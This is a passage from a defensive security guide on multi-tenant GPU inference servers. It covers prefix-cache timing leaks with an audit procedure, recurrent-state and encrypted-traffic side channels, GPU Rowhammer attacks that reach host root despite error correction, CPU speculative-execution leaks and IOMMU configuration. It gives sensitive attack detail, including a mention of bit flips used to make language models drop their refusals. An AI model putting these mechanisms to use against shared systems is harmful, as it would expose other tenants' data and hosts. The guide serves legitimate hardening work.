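Recurrent state changes how prefix caching works. *Tandem* (2026) gives the example of two prompts that share their first 350 tokens. The server can cut the KV cache back to 350 entries, but the recurrent state already mixes in the later tokens. To resume at that point, the server needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the state saved after token 350.

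Checkpoints are large, so servers save few of them. *FrontierReplay* (2026) reports that vLLM saves one every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, and *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) reports that SGLang saves one every 8,192 by default. Such long gaps should make it much harder for an attacker to guess a prompt token by token, but the attacker could still confirm a guess at a long document. Both papers propose ways to reuse prefixes at finer intervals, which would speed up the server but could also bring back the finer timing signal.

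The recurrent state also holds private information. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model invented personal histories and read 0.17 per cent of its state. This let them identify which of four private conditions a person had in 84 to 89 per cent of cases; chance would be 25 per cent. After 24 more turns of harmless conversation, they were still right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for matched histories without the secret. Deleting a fact from the visible conversation therefore doesn't remove it from a state that the server keeps using.

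For this, the attacker needs access to part of the state, perhaps through a poorly protected cache or a transfer between machines. Fu and colleagues also tried to infer users' ages from the power consumption of a whole A100 while the model ran in a MIG instance. In a test where an ordinary account sent the requests and read the power data, the estimates were off by 9.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median. The leak is weak, and the attack depended on the service letting the attacker continue the victim's session with harmless text. Operators should still protect recurrent states as carefully as prompts and clear them when a session ends.

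### Defences and their costs

By default, vLLM and SGLang reuse prefixes without checking who sent them, as obormot reported in April 2026, so operators have to separate customers themselves. vLLM labels each cache block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its tokens and the blocks before it. The operator can add a salt, a value specific to each customer, so that the same text gets a different label for each one. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes the SGLang equivalent, a separate search tree for each customer. Tenant A's server should derive the salt from the customer's identity and a secret key, so that one customer can't choose another's salt.

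Keeping customers' caches separate slows the system when customers have a lot of text in common. Pennas and Guarnieri (2026) proposed a compromise, *CacheSolidarity*, which records who created each block. When a second customer reuses a block, the system marks that block. Other customers can then share the text up to the mark, but not the first customer's text beyond it. In a test with 20 guesses at a secret, the correct guess stood out clearly on ordinary vLLM but not with CacheSolidarity.

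Another approach is to keep sharing the cache but delay hits until they look like misses. Delaying every hit removes the speed benefit for users, although the operator still saves GPU time. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) adds the delay only after many different continuations of the same sensitive opening have arrived, which suggests that someone is guessing the rest of the prompt.

| Defence | Measured cost | Attack that remains |
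|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per customer | About 45% longer median wait for the first token on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load; almost none when customers share no text | Between people who use the same account |
| CacheSolidarity | Roughly 5–10% worse than full sharing | A correct first guess; guesses at a prompt's first block |
| Larger cache blocks | Not measured; Song and colleagues expect little | With four-token units, a simulated attack recovered 49% of tokens, down from 91.5% with single tokens |
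| Delay on every hit | The whole time saving for users, often up to 73% | Differences that imperfect padding fails to hide |
| Mirage | The wait of a normal miss, but only for openings under attack; up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches | The first few guesses, before the delay begins |

CacheSolidarity and Mirage both defend against long series of guesses. Neither would protect the law firm in the earlier example, because the rival needed only one request. Administrators can also set CacheSolidarity to switch off its protection automatically when cache hits and misses look alike, so a badly chosen threshold could leave customers exposed.

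Tenant A should therefore give each customer a separate cache. To keep some of the benefit of sharing, it can apply the salt only after its own system prompt, so that all customers still share that part. This is safe only if the system prompt isn't secret. If a test confirms the separation, tenant A could lower the threat's likelihood from 3 to 1 and its score from 9 to 3.

### Testing for the leak between two accounts

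An operator can adapt the audit by Gu and colleagues and run it between two of its own accounts:

1. From the first account, send a prompt of about 5,000 random letters separated by spaces.
2. From the second, send a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a new ending, and time the first token.
3. Also from the second, time a completely new random prompt of the same length.
4. Collect 250 timings of each kind in random order, with new text every time.
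5. Compare the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
6. Repeat the test with one account in both roles. If caching is on but no difference appears, the test can't detect hits, and a clean result between two accounts proves nothing.

The number of repetitions depends on how large the timing difference is compared with the noise. For a simple comparison of averages, each set needs roughly

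n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² (σ / Δ)²

timings, where Δ is the average difference between hits and misses, σ is the standard deviation of the timings, and z₁ and z₂ set the acceptable risks of a false alarm and a missed leak. With risks of 5 and 10 per cent, this comes to about 17 timings when the difference equals the noise, but 1,700 when it is a tenth as large. Gu and colleagues accepted a false-alarm risk of only one in 100 million. That raises the first number to about 95, so their 250 left some margin.

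Most false alarms come from careless comparisons. A cache miss on a short prompt can be faster than a hit on a long one, so the prompts need the same number of tokens. Repeating a prompt creates a hit on the tester's own earlier request. If all the misses come first and the hits later, a change in server load can look like a leak. Common text is also unsuitable because another customer may already have sent it.

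The test can also miss a real leak. Pennas and Guarnieri found that queueing on a busy server makes hits as slow as misses, so the operator should test at a quiet time. Large services may also send the two requests to different servers. For two of the APIs in the audit, the first account had to send each prompt up to 25 times before a difference appeared, though a test still cost less than $10. DeepSeek's API reported cache hits, but Gu and colleagues saw no difference in its response times, so if an API reports how many tokens came from the cache, the operator should check that number as well.

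### Leaks in encrypted traffic

Someone who can watch a customer's encrypted network connection can learn about their conversations without an account or a shared machine, because the size and timing of the packets depend on the answer. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, by Schneier, collects three studies of this. One identified the topic of conversations with open-source systems with over 90 per cent precision. Another studied speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. It used the pattern of right and wrong guesses to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, with over 75 per cent accuracy at a low randomness setting. The third, *Whisper Leak*, covered 28 models. For many of them, its attack picked out 5 to 20 per cent of conversations on a sensitive topic without any false alarms. Random padding, sending tokens in batches and adding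 dummy packets all weakened the attack, but none of them stopped it completely.

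## Bit flips in GPU memory and the limits of error correction

Rowhammer flips bits in memory by accessing nearby memory very often, which can let a tenant change data it has no permission to write. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014 and first demonstrated it on a discrete graphics card in 2025. Error correction stopped the first attacks on these cards, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence, but researchers bypassed it in August 2026.

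This threat ranked only seventh on the example server, whose 80 GB cards use HBM. Nobody has shown a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. The threat belongs near the top of the list for some workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, which cloud providers also rent out.

### How Rowhammer works

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read any data, the chip has to activate the whole row that contains it. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells lose charge faster. If this happens often enough, a bit in one of those rows changes value.

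As with timing leaks, the attacker accesses only its own memory, so permission checks don't prevent the attack. The victim's data only has to be in a nearby row.

DRAM loses charge over time, so the memory regularly refreshes every row to restore its contents. GDDR6 refreshes each row at least every 32 milliseconds. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that weak cells in the cards they examined typically flipped after about 11,000 activations. Older DDR3 memory needed about 139,000. A GDDR6 bank can activate a new row roughly every 47 nanoseconds, which allows some 680,000 activations between two refreshes of the same row, about 60 times as many as an attacker needs.

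Manufacturers added a defence called target row refresh. The memory chip monitors for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also access many decoy rows until the chip stops tracking the ones used in the attack.

Better defences include refresh management and per-row activation counting. With refresh management, the GPU gives a busy bank extra time for refreshes. With per-row activation counting, the chip counts every row's activations instead of estimating which rows are under attack. The GDDR6 standard includes refresh management but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The DDR5 standard also includes it, but Hu and colleagues cite studies of computers with DDR5 memory that found no processors using it.

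### What one flipped bit can do

The harm depends on which bit flips. Suppose one of a model's weights is 0.05, stored as a 16-bit floating-point number with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes the weight by about 0.00003, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and turns 0.05 into about 3,277. That value then feeds into everything the model calculates afterwards. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in language models, the same flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

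An attacker may prefer a change that nobody notices. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work that used bit flips to make language models answer requests they should refuse. An operator would take much longer to notice this than to notice a model producing nonsense.

A flip in a page table can do more damage than one in a model weight. Changing one bit of an entry's page number makes the entry point to a different page. With 2 MB pages, a flip in the bit that stands for 1,024 pages moves the destination by 2 GB.

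The attacker tries to flip a bit in one of its own page tables so that the altered entry points to another page table. It can then write entries of its choice and read or change anything in GPU memory. Each entry also records whether its page is in GPU memory or host memory. The attacker can change this field to direct the GPU's DMA at host memory, where the next obstacle is the IOMMU, if it is enabled.

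### From eight flips to control of the host

The first demonstration, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), produced only eight bit flips across four memory banks of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. On a time-sliced card, one flip in a top exponent bit of another user's model was enough to reduce accuracy to below 1 per cent for each of the five image-recognition models tested. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

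Three attacks on page tables followed in 2026. In *GDDRHammer*, an ordinary program gained access to all of the host's memory in an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the earlier search for weak cells. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) gained the same kind of access and used it to become root, the Linux account with full control of the machine. It also reported more than 1,100 bit flips on a GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card. These two attacks reached host memory only with the IOMMU disabled.

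GPUBreach succeeded even with the IOMMU enabled. Lin and colleagues first took control of the card's memory, then read a language model's weights and secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library, both belonging to other processes. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library in GPU memory, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero without changing their weights.

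Lin and colleagues then attacked the host through the GPU driver. The IOMMU can't block all access to host memory, because the driver and the card have to exchange data there. The driver trusted some of the data that the card could write. By falsifying that data, they exploited flaws in the driver to make it write outside its own buffers, and from there they became root, even though the IOMMU was working correctly.

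All these attacks assumed that error correction was off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that condition. Earlier attacks had accessed each decoy row about as often as the rows next to the victim. GPUThor concentrated its accesses on those adjacent rows and still escaped the chip's tracking.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Furthest result | IOMMU | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
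| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined another user's model | Not relevant | Off |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Other processes' GPU memory, then root on the host | On | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | All host memory | Off | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root on the host | On | On |

The flip counts all come from tests without error correction. On an RTX A5000, GPUThor produced 377,552 flips per GB. Only some flips land where an attacker can use them, so more flips make an attack much faster. With error correction off, the full GPUBreach attack on an A6000 took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and about one minute with GPUThor's.

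### How error correction works and fails

The error-correcting codes discussed here can correct one flipped bit per block of data and detect two. They do this by allowing only certain combinations of data and check bits, chosen so that any two differ in at least four bits.

If one bit in a block flips, the block differs from the correct combination in one place and from every other valid combination in at least three, so the memory controller can safely restore the nearest one. After two flips, another valid combination may be as close as the correct one, so the controller can only report an error. After three, the block may be just one bit away from the wrong valid combination. The controller then flips a fourth bit, which changes the block to that wrong combination, and reports a successful correction.

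| Flipped bits in one block | Action | Entry in the error counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restores the correct data | Corrected error |
| 2 | Can't restore the data, so stops the GPU | Uncorrectable error |
| 3 | May change a fourth bit and pass on wrong data | Corrected error |

NVIDIA hasn't published its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the A6000's behaviour that each block has 16 bytes of data and one check byte. If so, the code may be slightly weaker than the table suggests, and some double flips might go undetected too. In theory, a code needs nine check bits to detect every pair of flips in 128 bits of data, and one byte provides only eight.

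Error correction was effective against the early attacks because two flips hardly ever landed in the same block. If n flips fall at random among B blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

n² / 2B.

The four banks tested on the A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks. With GPUHammer's eight flips, the chance of a double flip is about one in a million. GDDRHammer's 379 flips raise it to one in 500. GPUThor produced about 57,000 flips in four banks. The formula predicts 49 double flips for that number, and Lin and colleagues found 53.

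The formula also comes close for the other cards. Its predictions stand next to the actual counts, again from four banks per card with error correction off:

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips predicted | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 | 0 |

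In total, there were 387 double flips and 2 triple flips. The banks contain 1 to 2 per cent of each card's memory, so a search of a whole card would probably find many more. The number of double flips grows with the square of the total number of flips, so an attack that caused three times as many flips would produce about nine times as many double flips. Error correction that seems adequate can therefore become inadequate after a small improvement in attacks.

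Lin and colleagues could test error correction only on their own A6000, because the provider they rented the other three cards from didn't let them turn it on. In four of the A6000's memory banks, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, in which three flips led the hardware to change a fourth bit.

### Why a detected error came too late

After an uncorrectable error, the GPU stops every program and needs a reset, but programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds first and can use the damaged data. If the damaged block belongs to a page table, the GPU follows the wrong entry. Ten milliseconds is more than ten million clock cycles, and Lin and colleagues needed less than one millisecond to gain root access.

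The hardware also applied corrections to blocks it had already flagged as uncorrectable. This changed more bits, leaving each of the 94 errors with 2 to 13 wrong bits. The results were harder to predict, but 26 of the errors were still suitable for an attack.

The number of flipped bits determines whether the IOMMU helps. The GPU stops soon after a double flip, which made GPUBreach's route through the driver difficult to use, so the attack succeeded only on hosts without an active IOMMU. A triple flip does not stop the GPU, and Lin and colleagues gained root access with both the IOMMU and error correction on.

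Error correction did slow the attack. Finding usable flips without setting off uncorrectable errors took about four days on the A6000, although the attack then took less than two minutes. Weak cells differ from one card to the next, so a tenant who receives a different card every few hours would have to start again each time. Rotating cards this way helps only if the tenant can't easily get the same card back.

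Disrupting the service is simpler, because any uncorrectable error will do. Lin and colleagues caused about one per hour on the A6000 and estimated one every 20 minutes on the A5000. If an attack takes T hours to stop the card and the operator needs R hours to bring it back, the share of time lost is

R / (T + R).

With 23.5 errors per day of hammering, the mean time between errors, T, is about 1.02 hours. If each repair takes a typical 0.3 hours, the card is out of service 22.7 per cent of the time, or about five and a half hours a day.

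The card may also need replacing. After each uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares. A ninth error leaves the card flagged as faulty and eligible for return, which happened to the A6000 within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could exploit this to get a new card under warranty.

### Which cards are vulnerable

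| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards tested without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere generation | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000; GeForce RTX 3060 | A10, mobile RTX 3080 |
| GDDR6, Ada generation | None | RTX Ada workstation cards, L4, L40 |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM | None | A30, A100 |

Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* also reports unsuccessful tests on cards with GDDR7.

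Some news coverage made the problem seem broader than the experiments showed. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* lists the Ada generation as affected, but Hu and colleagues found no flips on any of the eight Ada cards they tested. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root on four types of card with error correction on, but Lin and colleagues did this only on the A6000.

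Two cards of the same model can differ in how easily their bits flip. Hu and colleagues found flips on 16 of 17 A6000s, at rates from 233 to 4,051 per GB. An operator who finds no flips on one card therefore learns little about the rest of the fleet. Vulnerability also doesn't depend on memory type alone, since the A10 appears to resist the attack despite having the same generation of chip and the same kind of memory as the vulnerable cards. This benefits operators who rent out virtual GPUs on the A10, but the reason is unknown. Lin and colleagues suggest that these cards may have a different form of target row refresh, which a more sophisticated attack might still overcome.

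Hu and colleagues cite research that found Rowhammer flips in HBM2 memory chips, so at least some of these chips are physically vulnerable. Nobody has yet shown that a program on a GPU can access HBM in the way needed to exploit this weakness. Newer memory such as HBM3 and GDDR7 also has on-die error correction, a code inside the memory chip that can hide single flips from both attackers and researchers. However, researchers have already defeated on-die correction in the DDR5 memory of ordinary computers.

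An operator choosing cards today has good reason to prefer HBM for tenants it doesn't trust. But the number of bit flips on GDDR6 cards rose by a factor of thousands in little more than a year, so the lack of known attacks on HBM is weak evidence that it will still be safe in two years.

### NVIDIA's two notices

NVIDIA issued its first notice on 9 July 2025, in response to GPUHammer. As quoted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, NVIDIA said the researchers had attacked an A6000 without system-level error correction, which administrators can switch on or off. NVIDIA advised customers to switch it on. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Hopper and Blackwell cards with on-die correction use it automatically.

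This was reasonable advice at the time, since GPUHammer had found only single-bit flips. But many cards continued to run without protection. GPUBreach, by Lin and colleagues, found two cloud providers that rented out A4000s and A6000s with error correction off by default.

NVIDIA's second notice, in August 2026, followed GPUThor. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA recommended using both error correction and the IOMMU, told operators to deal with shared GDDR6 systems first, and warned that a driver update would not completely fix the problem. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* adds that NVIDIA recommended monitoring error reports and restricting programs from untrusted users.

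Together, these measures block the attack through double flips but not the one through triple flips, which succeeded with both protections on. The case for restricting untrusted programs is therefore stronger than its place at the end of a list suggests. The Next Web gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for GPUThor's code, so operators should now assume that attackers have it.

### What an operator can do

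Error correction is still worth having on the affected cards because it defeats the four earlier attacks and turns an attacker's one-minute job into one that takes days. On an A6000 it uses 3 GB of the 48 GB of memory, or 6.25 per cent, and slows programs by up to 10 per cent. Some cards don't offer it at all. Tenants on an affected card should check whether error correction is on, and ask the provider to enable it if they can't do so themselves.

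Operators should also stop sharing affected cards between tenants who distrust each other. This keeps an attacker away from other tenants' data on the card but does not protect the host. In GPUThor's attack with error correction on, the attacker had the A6000 to itself. Because containers share the host's driver, a tenant with an affected card needs its own server, or at least its own virtual machine with passthrough. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's driver still has to get past the hypervisor and the IOMMU to reach anyone else.

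The remaining defence is to notice an attack in progress. Three readings help, although each can miss something:

| Reading | Where it fails | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | Includes triple flips that the hardware got wrong; stops counting reliably after a few thousand | Compare with the card's normal rate; after a sharp rise, stop the tenant's programs and take the card out of shared use |
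| Uncorrectable errors | The attacker may have become root before the GPU stops | On an affected card, treat the host as compromised until checks show otherwise |
| Retired rows | Triple flips don't cause any | Find out which tenant had the card each time |

Corrected errors should give the earliest warning of an attack. An attacker is likely to cause many single-bit flips during the days it takes to find usable ones, and each adds to the count. The alarm must respond to the first sharp rise, because the counter may later stop rising while the attack continues. It should also run on another machine and collect readings every few minutes, because an attacker who gains root access can falsify anything stored on the host but can't change readings already collected.

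Hiding the error counts from tenants would not help much. Lin and colleagues used the counts to find weak cells, but they could also recognise a corrected error from the extra time a GPU kernel took to finish.

Tenants can check their own data too. If tenant A had to use an affected card, it could regularly compute a checksum of its weights and compare it with a stored value. This takes little time, since even a workstation card can read all its memory in well under a second. The checksum would miss the altered instruction in GPUBreach, so tenant A should also send the model a few fixed test questions and compare the answers. Neither check is reliable once an attacker controls all the card's memory, because the attacker could restore the original data whenever a check is due.

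A lasting solution has to come from manufacturers. Stronger error-correcting codes could repair several flips in one block, but they would use more memory and bandwidth. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping page tables physically apart from tenants' data, or placing them unpredictably. NVIDIA might be able to do this in the driver, but it would have to account for the memory's internal layout, because rows with neighbouring numbers aren't always physically adjacent.

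The earlier likelihood rating of 1 for GPU 7 can stand as long as the card has HBM. If the operator replaced it with an A6000 without error correction, the rating should rise to 5, which would raise the score from 5 to 25, above every other threat on the list. For an A6000 with error correction, an active IOMMU and working alarms, 3 would be a fair estimate, giving a score of 15. Tenant A's entry for the residual risk should name the card model and expire as soon as anyone demonstrates bit flips on a GPU with HBM.

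## Hardening the Linux kernel under a GPU workload

Better cards would remove the threat of bit flips, but tenants A and B would still share one Linux kernel, and whoever controls it controls both tenancies. An administrator can make a takeover harder by configuring the processor's protections and the IOMMU, restricting which code may enter the kernel, and managing updates. The processor's protections and the IOMMU come first because they take effect when the machine boots.

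### How processors leak data

In speculative execution, a processor predicts from past behaviour which way a program will branch, runs ahead on that prediction and discards the results if it was wrong. This makes programs much faster, but the discarded work leaves traces in the caches. An attacker can train the branch predictor, the part of the processor that makes these predictions, so that the Linux kernel or a hypervisor briefly runs instructions that access secret data. The attacker can then work out the data by timing memory reads.

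The first such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, became public in 2018. Five recent attacks matter for a shared host. The last column gives the time to read 2 KB, roughly the text of a 500-token prompt, once the attacker knows where the text is in memory.

| Attack | Public since | What the attacker reads | Shown on | Bytes per second | 2 KB prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Solo | May 2025 | Linux kernel memory, from a program | Recent Intel | up to 17,000 | 0.1 seconds |
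| L1TF Reloaded | August 2025 | Another virtual machine's memory | Older Intel | about 1 | 33 minutes |
| VMScape | September 2025 | The hypervisor's own process, from a virtual machine | AMD Zen 4 | 32 | 1 minute |
| Interrupt Injection | August 2026 | Linux kernel memory, from a program | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 | 6 minutes |
| Branch Target Reuse | September 2026 | Linux kernel memory, from a program | Recent Intel | 8, or about 5,500 | 4 minutes, or 0.4 seconds |

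L1TF is a 2018 flaw that lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the first-level cache of its processor core. Cloud providers contained it by emptying that cache before a virtual machine runs and by keeping different customers off the same core at the same time. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues bypassed both measures. They found code in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that would speculatively load data of their choice into the cache while another part of their virtual machine read it out.

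On Google's cloud, researchers recovered a web server's private key from a neighbouring virtual machine in 25 of 28 runs, after 14.2 hours on average. Heavy activity on the same host made no clear difference. On Amazon's cloud, the attack leaked only the host's own data, because Amazon had removed customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space. Google has since deployed a similar defence. The researchers had permission and attacked only their own machines, and neither company's monitoring detected the attacks. The Google machines they used were of the N1 type, to which customers can attach older GPUs such as the T4.

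VMScape got around a Linux protection that clears the branch predictor when the processor switches between ordinary programs. QEMU, a program that provides virtual machines with their devices, can run straight after a guest without such a switch, so the predictor was not cleared. According to the researchers' summary, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, a guest could steal disk-encryption keys from QEMU. Linux now clears the predictor before QEMU runs.

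*Training Solo*, a paper from the Amsterdam research group VUSec, describes attacks in which the Linux kernel's own code trains the branch predictor, so separating the kernel's predictions from those of user programs doesn't prevent the attacks. VUSec also found two Intel hardware flaws that made older guest-to-host attacks possible again.

Interrupt Injection works against a Linux defence that was supposed to be complete. Linux resets the predictor and relies on the reset state a few instructions later. In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan used timer interrupts to spoil that state in between. With every default protection on, they located the file that holds a machine's password hashes within 18 minutes in five of ten attempts. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected and attributes the problem to how Linux implemented the defence. Intel's *TONTOU*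 (2026) says that Intel has seen no complete attack on its own processors and plans no further guidance.

Kovacs (2026) reported the newest of the five on 29 September in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. The attack relies on predictions that remain after the code they belonged to is gone. On Linux it uses classic BPF, a small language programs use to give filters to the kernel. Press accounts of its speed differ widely, from 8 bytes per second in Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* to 5.4 to 5.7 KB per second in TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*. An administrator can't simply switch classic BPF off, because container software uses it to restrict which system calls a tenant may make.

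All five attacks read host memory, which holds prompts, answers and passwords, and often a copy of a weight file that Linux keeps after loading it. They can't reach weights that exist only on a GPU. The example server's threat list therefore needs another entry, and a likelihood of 2 seems fair for a patched machine. If the key to tenant A's stored weights is in host memory, the harm is 5 and the score 10, because even the slowest of these attacks can read a 32-byte key in about half a minute after locating it.

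### Choosing protections by attacker

In 2024, Linux had code against about 15 such flaws, and AMD's *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024) observed that few people understood them or knew when to worry. AMD proposed letting administrators choose by type of attacker instead, and Linux adopted the idea in 2025. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* defines five types:

| Attack | Linux default | Example server |
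|---|---|---|
| Program against the Linux kernel | On | Needed |
| Program against another program | On | Needed |
| Virtual machine against the host | On if KVM is present | Needed once tenant B has a virtual machine |
| Virtual machine against another | On if KVM is present | Needed once both tenants have one |
| Across the two threads of a core | Partly on | Needed, unless the tenants never share a core |

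The `mitigations=` boot option sets all five. Its default, `auto`, suits most shared machines and will include protections against future flaws as Linux gains them. Turning off the protection in the first row also weakens the one in the second, because the kernel has a map of all physical memory, and a program that can read the kernel's data can reach other programs' data through that map.

A tenant with a whole server to itself can reasonably switch off all the kernel's protections for speed if the server runs only the tenant's own finished code. Doing so is unsafe if AI agents write and run programs there, because an agent's program could then read secrets from outside its sandbox.

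Kernel options for individual flaws override the general `mitigations=` option. An old line copied from a tuning guide can therefore leave one protection off even though `mitigations=auto` appears to cover everything. Linux lists the state of each known flaw in a set of small files, so an administrator can check for this. However, the files don't show whether an enabled defence actually works, and on Trujillo and Yan's test machine one didn't.

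### Simultaneous multithreading and core scheduling

Most server processors run two hardware threads on each core, a technique called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). The two threads share the first-level cache and much of the branch predictor, so a tenant on one can often learn about a tenant on the other. By default, Linux leaves SMT on and applies the protections that work with it. The setting `mitigations=auto,nosmt` turns SMT off if the processor has a flaw that requires this.

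Core scheduling is a compromise. SMT stays on, but Linux lets only programs that trust each other use the two threads of a core at once. The administrator or the container software has to label each tenant's programs, and unlabelled ones all count as one group. Hertogh and colleagues set out what a hostile virtual machine could still read through L1TF in each case, besides its own data:

| Clearing of the first-level cache | SMT on | Core scheduling | SMT off |
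|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Host and other tenants | Host and other tenants | Host and other tenants |
| In selected cases | Host and other tenants | Host | Some host data |
| Before every run of a virtual machine | Host and other tenants | Host | Nothing |

Both clouds in the experiment were in the middle cell, with core scheduling and selective clearing. L1TF Reloaded used the remaining access to the host to gain access to other tenants. Core scheduling even helped the attack by guaranteeing that the attacker's two threads ran on the same core.

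A simpler arrangement is possible on a GPU server, where tenants usually rent a fixed share of the processor along with their cards. The operator can assign each tenant whole cores for the whole tenancy, so no two tenants ever share a core. This adds no overhead while the shares are fixed. The Linux kernel still does work for each tenant on that tenant's cores, so an attack on the host's own data remains possible on older Intel processors. Those processors need either SMT turned off and full clearing, or replacement.

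### Spill the Beans and shared memory pages

Some cache leaks don't need speculative execution. For each token it processes, a language model first looks up a row of numbers in its embedding table, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. If an attacker's program shares the memory that holds this table, it can time its own reads of a row to tell whether the model has just used that row.

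In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) used a cache side channel to recover tokens from models running in llama.cpp on a machine with an Intel processor and a gaming GPU. The attacker had no access to the GPU. On average, it recovered 80 to 90 per cent of a random API key from a single answer. Recovering the whole key took between 9 and 66 exchanges in which the key appeared, depending on how many tokens the attacker watched. Watching more tokens covers more of the vocabulary, but the attacker checks each token less often, and the evidence may leave the cache before the next check.

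With ordinary English, the attacker recovered up to 40 per cent of the tokens. The attacker watched only the most common tokens, mostly words like "the" and "to", and recovering those alone reveals little about a text. The result for keys is more serious.

The attack requires the attacker and victim to share physical memory. Linux's memory deduplication feature, Kernel Same-page Merging (KSM), can cause this by finding pages with identical contents and keeping a single shared copy. With KSM off, each virtual machine has its own copy of the table, so an attacker who times reads of its own copy learns nothing about the others. Disabling KSM uses more host memory but doesn't slow the host unless memory runs short. Adiletta and Sunar say operators generally avoid disabling it because of the performance loss. That loss should be small on a GPU server with few virtual machines and little duplicated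 data.

An administrator who stops KSM also has to separate the pages it has already merged. Writing 0 to its control file only stops further merging, while writing 2 also undoes earlier merges.

Turning KSM off doesn't protect containers that open the same file. Linux keeps one cached copy of a file, however many programs read it, and in the experiment the attacker timed reads of the model file. Tenants therefore need separate copies of any model they both use, rather than a shared folder of popular models. Tenant A's model is private, but if tenant A adapted it from a public model without changing the embedding table, tenant B could load the public model and, with KSM on, the kernel might merge the two tables.

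It is unclear how far the attack carries over to other serving software. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that NVIDIA's unified memory kept a copy of the table on the host, but llama.cpp normally leaves this table in host memory anyway. vLLM loads the table onto the GPU, so it should be less exposed. Other cache attacks work without shared pages but are harder to carry out. Some Intel processors can divide the last-level cache between tenants, which limits those attacks too.

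### Confining the GPU with the IOMMU

The IOMMU keeps a table for each device, or group of devices, of the host memory it may reach. When the GPU driver prepares a buffer for a transfer, Linux adds the buffer's pages to the table, and it removes them afterwards. A request for any other address fails. How much this protects depends on the mode:

| Mode | Host memory the GPU can reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|
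| Off | All of it | None |
| Identity | All of it, if the host's own driver runs the card | Almost none |
| Translated, lazy | Current buffers, and for a moment those just released | Small |
| Translated, strict | Current buffers only | Extra work at each release |

Identity mode can be misleading because the firmware and boot messages report that the IOMMU is on, even though it doesn't confine GPUs run by the host's driver. It does confine cards that belong to virtual machines, but in the example server both tenants use containers and the host's driver runs all eight cards, so none of them are confined. Performance guides often recommend this mode under the name "pass-through", though it is unrelated to giving a virtual machine its own GPU. Two of the Rowhammer attacks on page tables reached host memory only with the IOMMU disabled, and they would probably have worked in identity mode too.

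The strict mode slows a device most when it uses many small, short-lived buffers, as fast network cards do. A serving program tends to set up its large transfer buffers once and keep them, so the mode should have little effect on GPU performance.

Traffic between cards is harder to handle because a PCIe switch can pass data straight from one GPU to another without going through the IOMMU. Access Control Services (ACS) makes the switch send this traffic up to the IOMMU for checking, but this slows direct transfers, so operators who train large models often turn it off. On the example server, ACS should stay on for the switch port that leads to GPU 7. Tenant A's cards will slow down little during the day if they exchange most of their data over NVLink. The IOMMU doesn't check NVLink traffic either, so the operator has to partition those links separately.

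Even in strict mode, the IOMMU leaves several gaps:

- It controls where the GPU may write but not what it writes. GPUBreach exploited this gap.
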